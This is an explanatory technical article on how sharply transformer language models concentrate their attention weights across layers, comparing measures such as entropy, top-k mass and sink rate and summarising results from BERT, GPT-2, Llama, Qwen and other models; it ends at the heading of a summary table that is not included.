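# How concentrated attention is at each layer of transformer language models

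## Attention weights, heads and layers

A transformer is a neural network that keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each item in a sequence and updates these vectors layer by layer. Attention is the operation that moves information between them. For each item, it assigns a weight to every item it can draw on, with the weights adding up to 1, and then averages those items' contents using these weights. Almost every large language model today is a transformer, and a large one computes millions of these sets of weights for a page of text. Some sets spread the weight nearly evenly over hundreds of words, while others put almost all of it on one.

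Attention is older than the transformer. Early neural translation systems compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-size vector and did poorly on long sentences. Attention addressed this by giving the output side of the network direct access to each source word, as *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) then introduced the first transformer, a translation network that dropped the older word-by-word processing and made attention the only link between words.

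### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with an index in a fixed vocabulary. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), the phrase "thanks for all the" becomes the indices 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. The model swaps each index for a vector that it learned in training. These vectors had 512 numbers in the original transformer and can have tens of thousands in large models. The model also encodes each token's position, either at this step or later, when it compares tokens with one another.

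The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Small models have about 12 layers and large ones 96 or more; Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 126. Because the number of layers varies so much, researchers often give depth as a percentage, so layer 25 of 126 is at about 20%.

Every layer has an attention part followed by a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately, so information from other tokens comes in only through the attention weights. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate why a model needs this information with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired." Here "it" means the chicken, but if the last word were "wide", it would mean the road. The vector for "it" alone isn't enough to determine which is meant.

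The results accumulate in what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). Each token has one running vector that passes through all the layers. A layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so the vector at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers below. If a layer adds almost nothing, the vector continues nearly unchanged, so part of a layer can stay idle without erasing what earlier layers computed.

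The residual stream also makes attention weights harder to interpret in deeper layers. By layer 20, the vector at the position of "road" includes information that earlier layers have added from the words before it. A large weight on that position means that the model is using the information in that vector, which may have little to do with the word "road" itself.

### From scores to weights

Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes its own set of weights. A head has three learned matrices, which turn each token's vector into three shorter vectors called the query, key and value. The head uses a token's query when the token is receiving information, and its key and value when the token is a possible source. The key helps determine how much weight the token gets, and the value is the content it passes on.

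For a receiving token i and a source token j, the head first computes a score, the dot product of query and key divided by the square root of their length d:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

A function called softmax turns the scores into weights. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total over all the tokens m that i can draw on:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The head's output for token i is the sum of the value vectors in these proportions:

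outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Another matrix projects this output to the dimension of the residual stream, and the layer adds the result to the stream. αᵢⱼ is the attention weight of query i on key j.

Suppose a query has four tokens to draw on, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exponential of the score | 7.39 | 2.72 | 1 | 1 |
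| Weight | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Doubled score | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight after doubling | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Doubling the scores keeps their order but raises the top token's share from 0.61 to 0.85 (the rows do not sum to exactly 1 because of rounding). The share rises because the gaps between the scores double. Scores of 12, 11, 10 and 10 would give exactly the same weights as 2, 1, 0 and 0, because the common factor cancels in the division. A gap of 1 between two scores makes one weight 2.7 times the other, and a gap of 4.6 makes it about 100 times the other. A head's attention is therefore sharp when one key scores well above the rest and broad when the scores are close together. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly 1 if a second token has a finite score, so "all on one token" is always an approximation.

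The more tokens a head attends over, the larger the gap in scores it needs to concentrate on one of them. If three tokens have equal scores, a fourth must score 3.3 higher to get 90% of the weight. With 999 other tokens at equal scores, the same lead gets it less than 3%, and it needs a lead of about 9.1 to reach 90%.

The division by √d affects how sharp attention is. Vaswani and colleagues reasoned that if the components of queries and keys were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d. Their heads used d = 64, which gives a standard deviation of 8. Two scores would then commonly differ by 8, which softmax turns into a ratio of nearly 3,000 to 1 between their weights. A head with random matrices would put almost all its weight on one token by chance, and they suspected that softmax would then pass back too little gradient for the network to learn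 well. Dividing by 8 reduces the standard deviation to 1. Under those assumptions, a head starts out fairly broad, and any extreme sharpness in the finished model comes from training.

Softmax also makes the weights of a query sum to 1, even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. If all four scores in the example fell to −50, each token would still get a weight of 0.25. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes a common explanation along these lines for much of the concentration in language models: when no key is relevant to a query, the weight still has to go somewhere, and the surplus collects on a few uninformative tokens.

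A head can add almost nothing, because its output also depends on the value vectors. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.01 contributes less than a weight of 0.1 on one of length 1. The weights therefore give the proportions in which a head combines the value vectors, but not the size of its output.

Some recent models relax the rule that the weights must sum to 1. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned bias that each head adds to the denominator of the softmax. If that extra term had a score of 2 in the example, the four weights would shrink to 0.38, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.05. They would sum to 0.62, and the remaining 0.38 would go to no token. Most existing measurements come from models without this bias.

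### The causal mask and the first token

A language model learns by predicting the next token, so a causal mask hides later tokens from it. Before the softmax, the model sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, whose exponential is 0. Later tokens therefore get a weight of exactly 0, and all the weight goes to the current and earlier tokens. In a square table of a head's weights, with a row for each query and a column for each key, every entry above the diagonal is 0 and each row sums to 1.

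The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the number of tokens available depends on position. The first token can attend only to itself, so its one attention weight is 1 in every head of every layer, even in heads that attend broadly at later positions. The second token can attend to two tokens, while at position 1,000, perfectly even attention puts a weight of 0.001 on each token. Any concentration figure for a whole layer combines queries from all these positions.

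Under causal masking, the first token is the only one visible to every query. Because no token precedes it, its vector at every layer is independent of the rest of the text. Many models place a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token there. In those models, the first position has the same vector at a given layer in every prompt, which gives every head a constant to draw on.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) notes that the first token can attract heavy attention without being a BOS token. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues trained small models of about 120 million parameters with and without a BOS token fixed at the start. Both kinds of model attended heavily to the first position, though those without the BOS token did so somewhat less. When the researchers removed the BOS token at test time from models that had always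 been trained with it, the concentration vanished and the predictions became much worse.

Not every transformer has a causal mask. The original translation network used one in the part that wrote the output, but not in the part that read the source sentence. BERT, a 2018 Google model for analysing text rather than writing it, has only the reading part. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) explains that BERT's tokens attend in both directions without restriction. Every query can therefore draw on the same tokens, and the first position is no more visible than any other. BERT's heads still concentrate weight on a few uninformative tokens, such as the markers that separate sentences, according to Su and colleagues. The mask seems to affect which tokens collect the weight more than it affects whether the weight concentrates at all.

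In the gpt-oss models, every other layer limits attention to the most recent 128 tokens, so most queries in a long text cannot attend to the first token in half the layers.

### Many heads at once

A head that averages over many positions loses resolution. To counter this, Vaswani and colleagues ran several heads side by side in each layer, each with its own matrices, so that one could weight the previous word heavily while another spread its weight over the sentence. They used 8 heads per layer. In the Llama 3.1 family, the smallest model has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all, and the 405B model has 128 in each of its 126 layers, or 16,128 in all.

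Heads in the same layer do not interact. Elhage and colleagues showed that the usual formula, which joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies by one large matrix, is equivalent to letting each head add its own contribution to the residual stream. They also distinguished a head's queries and keys, which determine the tokens it moves information from, from its values, which determine what information it moves. Concentration concerns only which tokens the information comes from.

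On a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the smallest Llama 3.1 model produces about a million sets of attention weights, 32,000 in each layer. A layer described as "broad" is broad on average across its 32,000 sets, so half its heads could be very sharp and the other half very broad.

Interpretability researchers usually ask whether a typical row of the weight table is close to one-hot, with one entry near 1 and the rest near 0, and at which depth this occurs. A head with such rows works much like a pointer that copies from a single token, while other heads blend information from several tokens. Entropy and top-k mass, the sum of the k largest weights, are two common measures of this concentration.

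Attention is mostly broad in the first layer, and in some models for about the first fifth of the layers. Through the long middle section, many heads put most of their weight on one token, but that token is usually the first in the text, an attention sink that draws weight regardless of its meaning. In roughly the last 15% of layers, many heads concentrate on other tokens, such as the query token itself or the one just before it. High concentration in the middle layers is therefore weak evidence that the heads have picked out the relevant words.

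This outline follows *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), which examined models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. The boundaries between the stretches of layers vary from model to model. Barbero and colleagues found that in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of all attention goes to the first token, BOS.

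## Ways to measure concentration, and where they disagree

The almost 80% reported for Llama 3.1 405B is the share of attention weight on one particular token. Other researchers report entropy or the number of tokens that together hold most of the weight. These figures can't be converted into one another, and one head can be more concentrated than another by one measure but less concentrated by a different one.

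Three hypothetical heads each have one query that can attend to 1,000 tokens. Head A gives every token a weight of 0.001. Head B puts 0.9 on the first token and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other 999, or about 0.0001 each. Head C gives 0.1 to each of ten relevant tokens and practically nothing to the rest.

| | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
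| Top-10 mass | 0.01 | 0.90 | 1.0 |
| Tokens needed for 75% of the weight | 750 | 1 | 8 |
| Tokens needed for 95% of the weight | 950 | 501 | 10 |
| Entropy (nats) | 6.91 | 1.02 | 2.30 |
| Effective number of tokens | 1,000 | 2.8 | 10 |
| Normalised entropy | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

Head A is the broadest in every row. Head B is sharper than head C by entropy but broader by top-10 mass.

### Largest weight, top-k mass and coverage count

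The simplest measures start by sorting a query's weights from largest to smallest, α₍₁₎ ≥ α₍₂₎ ≥ … ≥ α₍ₙ₎. The largest weight is α₍₁₎, and top-k mass is

Mₖ = α₍₁₎ + α₍₂₎ + … + α₍ₖ₎

The coverage count fixes the share p and leaves the number of tokens open:

Nₚ = the smallest k for which Mₖ ≥ p

Work on long texts often uses both measures, because a model runs faster if its heads skip tokens that carry little weight. *Twilight* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines them as two rules for choosing which tokens to keep, either the k tokens with the most weight or the fewest tokens that reach a set share of it. It points out that a fixed k keeps too many tokens for a focused head and too few for a diffuse one. *Double-P* (Ni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on prompts of about 8,000 tokens. With k set to 256, the average number of tokens that heads needed to reach 95% of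 the weight, more than 20% of heads still fell short of 95%.

There is no standard k or p. *Kascade* (2025) uses the top 256 tokens, *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) counts the tokens needed to reach 75% of the attention weight, and *SPARTA* (2026) counts those needed to reach 90%. The choice can change which of two heads ranks as more concentrated. Head B reaches 75% of its weight with 1 token and head C with 8, but reaching 95% takes 501 tokens for B and only 10 for C.

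The reversal comes from the shape of the running total Mₖ. For head B it starts at 0.9 and barely rises. For head C it climbs by 0.1 with each token and overtakes B at the tenth. Measures that depend mostly on the first few tokens will rank B as sharper, and measures that depend on nearly all of the weight will rank C as sharper. Largest weight, top-k mass, coverage count and entropy can disagree about which of two heads is sharper only if the heads' running totals cross. If one head's total is at least as high as the other's at every k, all four measures rank it as at least as sharp.

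Coverage counts also have a long upper tail, so the average over heads can be misleading. Nine heads like C each need 10 tokens to cover 95% of the weight, but adding one head like B raises the average to 59. *SPARTA* reports each head's median over queries, which a few extreme queries affect much less than they would a mean.

### Entropy and the effective number of tokens

Attention entropy uses every weight and needs no cut-off:

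H = −Σⱼ αⱼ ln αⱼ

A weight of 0 adds nothing to the sum. Natural logarithms give a result in nats. Some researchers use base 2 and report bits, which makes every value 1.44 times larger, so head A's 6.91 nats equal 9.97 bits.

The exponential of the entropy, exp(H), is the number of tokens a head with equal weights would have to cover to get the same entropy. It is exactly 1,000 for head A and 10 for head C. Head B's value of 2.8 is harder to picture, because B has one large weight and no second or third token that stands out. The first token contributes only 0.09 of B's 1.02 nats, and the 999 tokens that share a tenth of the weight contribute the other 0.92.

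A variant called Rényi entropy of order 2 reduces the influence of such small weights by squaring them all:

H₂ = −ln Σⱼ αⱼ²

Head B's entropy then drops to 0.21 nats, or 1.2 effective tokens, while A and C keep their values because the non-zero weights within each are equal. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses this version. For heads with one dominant token and a long tail, its figures aren't comparable with ordinary entropies.

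The maximum entropy over n tokens is ln n, so a longer context allows higher values. Normalised entropy divides by this maximum:

H_norm = H / ln n

Normalised entropy runs from 0 to 1, but a value of 0.5 does not mean that attention is spread over half the tokens. Over 1,000 tokens, 0.5 corresponds to about 32 effective tokens and 0.7 to about 126.

Researchers also differ in what they use for n. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) divides by the logarithm of the total number of image patches, which suits a model where every query can attend to all of them. Under a causal mask, the 50th query in a 1,000-token text can attend to only 50 tokens, so dividing its entropy by ln 1,000 instead of ln 50 would make its attention look more concentrated than it is. If every query in that text spread its attention evenly over the tokens available to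 it, dividing by ln 1,000 would give an average of 0.86 instead of 1.

It isn't always clear which scale an entropy value is on. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues define a "mixing score" as the unnormalised average entropy of a head's rows, and treat values above 0.7 as broad attention. In nats, 0.7 would mean about two effective tokens, which is too few to call broad, so the plotted scores are probably normalised even though the formula doesn't include that step.

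### Leaving out the first token

Head B looks sharp only because of the weight it puts on the first token. If a researcher drops that token and rescales the other weights to sum to 1, B's attention becomes uniform over the remaining 999 tokens, and its entropy of 6.91 nats makes it as broad as head A.

The total entropy splits into two parts. With a for the weight on the first token and H_rest for the entropy of the other weights after rescaling:

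H = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a) + (1 − a) H_rest

Head B's entropy is 0.33 + 0.1 × 6.91 = 1.02. Because the first token has a weight of 0.9, the entropy among the other tokens is multiplied by only 0.1. If B's remaining 0.1 were all on one other token, its entropy would be 0.33. A total entropy near or below 1 therefore gives little information about how selective a head is among the other tokens.

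In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) found that an average of 57% of the attention in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, went to the first token of the sentence. They therefore removed that token and rescaled the remaining weights before computing the entropy. They also excluded every query with more than 90% of its weight on the first token, because rescaling would make the small remainder count as much as a full set of weights. As a result, for heads that nearly always attend to the first token, the measured entropy describes only the unusual queries.

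The correction is large in newer models too. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured a mean entropy of 1.21 nats across the layers and heads of Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.61 without the first token. In effective tokens, these are 3.4 and 13.6. Both are valid, but the lower figure describes how a head distributes all its attention, and the higher one describes how it distributes the attention that doesn't go to the first token. A study that reports only one of them should also report the average weight on the first token.

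### What the discarded tail measures

Unlike entropy, top-k mass determines exactly how much a query's attention weights would change if the model kept only the k largest and rescaled them to sum to 1. Tzachristas, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance*, prove that the discarded mass equals the total-variation distance between the old and new weights, which is half the sum of their absolute differences.

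The proof takes a few lines. Call the discarded mass τ, so that τ = 1 − Mₖ. The tail weights all fall to 0, which changes them by τ in total. The model divides each kept weight by 1 − τ, so none of them shrinks. Their total goes from 1 − τ to 1, another change of τ. With P for the original weights, P̂ for the truncated ones and α̂ⱼ for a single truncated weight:

TV(P, P̂) = ½ Σⱼ |αⱼ − α̂ⱼ| = ½ (τ + τ) = τ

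A second identity links τ to Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Every kept weight grows by the same factor, 1/(1 − τ), so the logarithm in the KL formula is the same for all of them:

KL(P̂‖P) = Σⱼ α̂ⱼ ln(α̂ⱼ / αⱼ) = −ln(1 − τ)

Rearranging gives TV(P, P̂) = 1 − exp(−KL(P̂‖P)). For two arbitrary distributions, KL divergence only sets an upper limit on total variation, but for top-k truncation each determines the other. With the arguments reversed, KL(P‖P̂) is infinite whenever the discarded tokens have any weight, because P̂ gives them a probability of 0.

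Keeping ten tokens gives τ = 0.99 and a KL divergence of 4.6 nats for head A, τ = 0.10 and 0.10 nats for head B, and zero on both measures for head C. The two measures are nearly equal when τ is small.

A small τ still doesn't guarantee a small change in what the head writes to the residual stream. Tzachristas and colleagues show that the output shifts by exactly

‖change in output‖ = τ · ‖μ_tail − μ_head‖

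where μ_head and μ_tail are the weighted averages of the value vectors over the kept and the discarded tokens. Suppose the first token in head B has a value vector of length 0.01, and the other 999 have vectors of length 1 that all point the same way as the first. The full output has length 0.109. After truncation to ten tokens it has length 0.011. The model has discarded a tenth of the attention weight and lost nine tenths of the output.

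### Weight multiplied by value-vector length

An obvious remedy is to multiply each weight by the length of the vector it applies to:

αᵢⱼ ‖ṽⱼ‖

Here ṽⱼ is the value vector of token j after the head's output matrix has projected it to the residual stream's dimension. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed this measure in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* and applied it to BERT with 992 Wikipedia passages. BERT gives much of its attention to the sentence-separating marker, but the marker's vectors were short in the heads that weighted it most. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the marker and −0.06 for ordinary words. When weight was multiplied by vector length, the marker's contribution was small.

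With the vector lengths from the truncation example, the first token's share in head B falls from 90% to 8% and the effective number of tokens rises from 2.8 to about 750, so B is a broad head by this measure.

Cunningham and Cirone found a similar shift in real models. In the smallest Llama model they tested, with 1 billion parameters, the first token had 63% of the attention weight but only 15% after they took vector length into account. In the 8B model, the same correction raised the mean entropy from 1.21 to 2.30 nats, mainly because it reduced the first token's share. With the first token left out, the correction hardly changed the entropy, from 2.61 to 2.58 nats.

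Length still ignores direction. Two long vectors that point opposite ways cancel, yet each gets a high score. Cunningham and Cirone therefore define a contribution weight with a third factor, the cosine of the angle between the value vector and the output oᵢ:

contributionᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ · (‖ṽⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) · cos(oᵢ, ṽⱼ)

These contributions sum to 1, but a token that pushes against the overall output has a negative contribution. The researchers compared the measures by ranking tokens with each one, removing the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens, and recording how much worse the model predicted the text. Raw attention weights gave the least reliable ranking and contribution weights the most reliable. The main test never removed the first token or other sinks, so sinks alone don't explain why raw weights did poorly.

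Accounting for direction as well as length does not always reduce the first token's share further. In the 1B model, the share was 24% by contribution weight, which includes direction, and 15% by length alone.

### Averages over heads and over queries

A figure for a whole layer has to combine many sets of weights, and the result can depend on whether the weights are averaged before or after entropy is calculated. Suppose a layer has ten heads, and each puts all its weight on a different token. Every head has an entropy of 0, so the average entropy is 0. If a researcher averages the heads' weights first, the result is 0.1 on each of ten tokens, with an entropy of 2.30 nats. Ten copies of head C would produce the same averaged weights.

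Averaging the heads' attention weights and then taking the entropy never gives a lower value than averaging the heads' separate entropies. The gap measures how much the heads' attention differs, and it can be as large as ln m for m heads, or 3.47 nats for a layer with 32 heads.

In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) average attention weights across heads before computing entropy. Their method is meant to make answers more factual by contrasting the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer, and two versions use attention entropy to choose that earlier layer. They suggest that low entropy may reflect strong reliance on specific evidence tokens. But averaged weights have low entropy only when most heads favour the same few tokens, which happens most easily when many heads attend to the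 first token. If a layer's heads focused on different pieces of evidence, its attention would be measured as broad.

Averaged entropy may still be useful for choosing a layer. Choosing the layer with the lowest entropy gave LLaMA-7B a score of 62.8% on one TruthfulQA metric, compared with 56.5% under an older selection rule. In the other five main models, the score changed by less than two points.

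Most studies compute an entropy for each head and query, then average the results. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) averages over queries, then over heads and layers. Computing entropy before averaging preserves the sharpness of individual heads, but the mean can still mislead when a layer has both sharp and diffuse heads. If half the heads put all their attention on one token and half spread it evenly over 1,000, the mean entropy is 3.45 nats, or 32 effective tokens, though no head in the layer is close to that value.

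Researchers must also choose which queries to include. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* uses only the last token of each of 50 texts. The last query can attend to every token in the text, so the maximum entropy is the same for all texts of equal length, and the model uses this query's output to predict the next token. For a 1,000-token text, using only the last query also reduces the number of weights to analyze per head from 500,500 under the causal mask to 1,000.

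One query may be a poor sample, though. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) plots the entropy of each head against the position of the query. Some heads stay below about 0.00001 nats throughout, so any query would represent them well. In others, entropy varies with the query and the context, so a measurement taken at a full stop may differ from one taken a word earlier. Ni and colleagues saw comparable variation during text generation, where the number of tokens needed for 95% of the weight changed from one generated token to the next.

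Averaging over all queries smooths this out but includes the early positions, where entropy cannot be high. A head that spreads its attention evenly at each of 1,000 positions averages 5.91 nats over all queries, compared with 6.91 at the last query. An all-query average therefore makes the same broad head look somewhat sharper than a last-query figure does.

### Which tokens receive the weight

Measures based on sorted weights, such as entropy, top-k mass and coverage count, ignore which tokens receive the weights. A head that always puts all its weight on the first token has a row entropy of 0, and so does a head that always puts all its weight on the previous token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues list this as a limitation of their mixing score, which separates broad heads from sharp ones but cannot distinguish between sinks, previous-token heads and heads that attend to the query token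 itself.

To separate them, a researcher can look down the columns of the weight table. The average weight that token j receives from all T queries is

cⱼ = (1/T) Σᵢ αᵢⱼ

The values of cⱼ sum to 1, so they have an entropy of their own. Column concentration is 1 minus its normalised value:

C = 1 − H(c) / ln T

This measure is 1 when a single token receives all the attention and 0 when every token receives the same amount. Computing it amounts to averaging the queries' weights before taking the entropy, the same step that blurred the ten heads. Averaging is useful here because it distinguishes a sink, which stays concentrated, from a previous-token head, which does not.

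The following values are for four idealised heads over a text of 1,000 tokens.

| Every query attends to | Mean row entropy | Column concentration | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first token | 0 | 1 | 500 |
| Itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The previous token | 0 | 0.00 | 1 |
| All visible tokens evenly | 5.91 | 0.06 | 250 |

Column concentration identifies the sink but gives the uniform head a score close to those of the two sharp positional heads. Row entropy separates the uniform head from the positional ones. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues considered combining the two measures into a single score but did not find it very informative.

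Their more common measure is the sink rate, the share of heads in a layer whose average weight on the first token is at least 0.3. A head at 0.31 counts the same as one at 0.99. The threshold is also too low for very short prompts. In a text of nine tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token an average of 0.31, because the early queries can attend to only a few tokens. Column concentration does not assume which token is the sink, and in Pythia 410M, a small open model, it revealed a head that sinks to a token other than the first.

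Attention distance, the last column of the table, is the average number of tokens between a query and the tokens it attends to, weighted by attention:

D = (1/T) Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (i − j)

Attention distance separates a previous-token head from one in which each token attends to itself, which the other two columns cannot do, but it does not measure concentration. A head that spreads its weight evenly over the current token and the 49 before it has a distance of 24.5 and an entropy of 3.91 nats. A head that splits its weight evenly between the current token and the one 49 places back has the same distance but an entropy of only 0.69 nats. Attention sinks distort distance badly, since a head that attends only to the first token gets the largest value in the table. Vig and Belinkov excluded attention to the first token before measuring distance in GPT-2. Without that step, a layer full of sink heads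 would look like one that specialises in long-range connections.

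## Attention entropy from the first layer to the last

In most models that researchers have measured, attention entropy is highest in the first layer or first few layers, then drops steeply. Some studies report low entropy throughout the middle layers, while others find a second stretch of broad attention there. Studies also disagree about whether attention sharpens or broadens near the last layer. They used different models, texts, queries and scales, which may explain some of the disagreement.

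### Early results from BERT and GPT-2

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) computed the average entropy of each attention head in BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, over 1,000 random Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens. Some heads, especially in the lower layers, were very broad and typically gave at most 10% of their weight to any single word. With that limit, a query's attention must cover at least ten words, so its entropy is at least ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The first layer had particularly broad heads.

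BERT's lower layers also contained heads with concentrated attention. Five heads in the model put more than half of their attention on the next token, and four of them were in layers 1 to 3.

Clark and colleagues then repeated the measurement with a single query, the special marker that opens every BERT input. In most layers the entropy barely changed, but in the last layer it was high, at 3.89 nats, or about 49 effective tokens out of at most 128. BERT was trained in part to judge, from this marker's final vector, whether two passages belonged together, so it was useful for the marker, unlike other tokens, to gather information from the whole input in the last layer.

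In GPT-2 small, Vig and Belinkov also found many high-entropy heads in layers 0 and 1, the first two of 12. They used 10,000 Wikipedia sentences averaging 27.7 tokens. Even a perfectly uniform head averages only about 2.4 nats on a sentence that short, so their raw values aren't comparable with those from long prompts. They also excluded the first token. This changes little in the initial layers, where heads give that token little weight, but it matters more in later layers, where some heads give it over 97% of their attention.

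In GPT-2, layer 5, head 1 attended sharply to distant tokens. Its mean attention distance of 14.2 tokens was the longest of all 144 heads, while its entropy of 0.41 nats, or about 1.5 effective tokens, was one of the lowest. The head concentrates on individual words in repeated phrases, and the repetitions are often far apart. Across all heads, distance and entropy had a moderate correlation of 0.61. Broad heads have long mean distances because they spread attention across the context, which may be why layers 0 and 1 had longer distances than layers 2 to 4. However, the deepest layers had the longest distances.

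### Profiles of recent models

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues computed a mixing score for each layer in several model families by averaging attention entropy over all queries and then over the layer's heads. The score starts at 0.7 to 0.75 and falls abruptly to 0.3 to 0.4 after the first few layers. The researchers base a three-phase theory of depth on this drop.

These scores are probably normalised to a scale from 0 to 1, although the formula in the latest version of the paper still doesn't divide by ln n. The size of the values suggests this, as does the combined score that the researchers considered, a weighted average of the mixing score and column concentration. Column concentration can't exceed 1, so averaging it with an entropy that can reach 7 nats would make little sense. If the scores are normalised, the drop in a text of 1,000 tokens is from roughly 126 to 178 effective tokens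 down to 8 to 16.

Attention in Bloom 1.7B broadens again in the last layers. Bloom was the only model in the comparison without rotary position embedding (RoPE), a method that encodes position by rotating queries and keys. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues think Bloom can't form sharp positional patterns without RoPE, but because only one model lacked it, other features of Bloom could also be responsible. The researchers saw much less variation in the early layers, where mixing scores were almost identical for the prompts with the strongest and weakest attention to the first token, out of 20,000 web texts.

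*Sparse Growing Transformer* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a training method that gives high-entropy heads extra computation, shows in more detail how entropy changes across layers. They used only the last token of each prompt as the query, divided its entropy by ln n, and averaged over heads. The models were Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, with 28 layers each, and LLaMA 3.2 1B, with 16. The prompts were 100 examples from each of 11 tasks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge, retrieval and question answering.

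Attention entropy followed a similar pattern across layers in all three models on every task. It fell sharply in the shallow layers, rose gradually and then declined in the middle layers, and rose again in the deep layers before a final drop. Average prompt length ranged from 78 to 3,760 tokens across tasks, so the pattern is not specific to short or long texts.

The levels are harder to compare across tasks, even after normalisation. A query that gives equal weight to ten tokens has a normalised entropy of 0.53 in a text of 78 tokens and 0.28 in one of 3,760. A value of 0.5 corresponds to about 9 effective tokens in the short text and 61 in the long one. Only four of the 448 heads in Qwen3-0.6B stayed above 0.5 on all 11 tasks. Three were in layer 1 and one was in layer 2, so the later rises in that model don't come from heads that are this broad on every task. Three other heads, in layers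 4, 25 and 28, stayed below 0.06 on every task, which is less than two effective tokens at any of these lengths.

The two Qwen3 models also had very similar patterns head by head, although the larger one uses vectors twice as long. LLaMA 3.2 1B had a different pattern. Chen and colleagues link these patterns to the number of layers and heads, which the Qwen3 models share. Models from one family also tend to share training data and methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

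Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, measured entropy while four models wrote answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 790 questions that invite plausible but false replies. Their values are unnormalised. For the chat version of LLaMA 3.2 1B, they list the five layers with the highest entropy and the five with the lowest. In the order of the layers, and assuming natural logarithms, these are:

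| Layer (of 16) | Entropy | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.79 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 2.38 | 10.8 |
| 8 | 2.74 | 15.5 |
| 9 | 2.64 | 14.0 |
| 10 | 2.32 | 10.2 |
| 13 | 1.35 | 3.9 |
| 14 | 1.17 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 1.38 | 4.0 |

Average entropy drops steeply between layers 1 and 2, but is almost back at its starting value by layer 8. The six layers missing from the table must have averages between 1.38 and 2.32, because they are among neither the five highest nor the five lowest.

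The other three models in the study had different profiles. Attention in Qwen3-1.7B was broadest in layer 2, with an entropy of 3.15, and sharpest in layer 25 of 28, at 0.84. In Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with 26 layers, it was broadest in layer 9, at 3.05, and sharpest in layer 18, at 1.31. The fourth model was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters that the company DeepSeek had trained further. Its attention was broadest in layer 8, at 2.45, and sharpest in the first of its 28 layers, at 1.20.

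Entropy profiles differed again on abstract reasoning puzzles, in which a model has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. For *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models on such puzzles and measured raw entropy in nats, averaged over heads and over the tokens of the new grid. Entropy in Qwen3-1.7B started at 4 to 4.4 nats and fell in the final layers. In Qwen1.5-MoE, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, it started at 5.5 to 6 nats, fell rapidly to between 2 and 3, and dropped again around layer 20.

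These results come from two puzzles, one with a small grid and one with a large grid. Nishat and colleagues chose puzzles that all the models solved after training on large grids but failed after training on small ones. But Qwen3-1.7B's entropy profile was nearly the same after either kind of training, so its success on these puzzles didn't depend on a visible change in average concentration.

They also tested T5Gemma, which has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output, and measured cross-attention from the decoder to the encoded input. After training on large grids, cross-attention entropy dropped to about 1 nat by the final layers. After training on small grids, it stayed between about 4.6 and 6.3 nats through much of the decoder. These values were calculated using only the attention weights on the new grid, rescaled to sum to 1, with the first output position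 as the only query. They don't belong in the same layer-by-layer profile as the other models' self-attention entropy.

### The profiles side by side

The table gives the main results in depth order. A dash marks a stretch for which a study gives no overall value.

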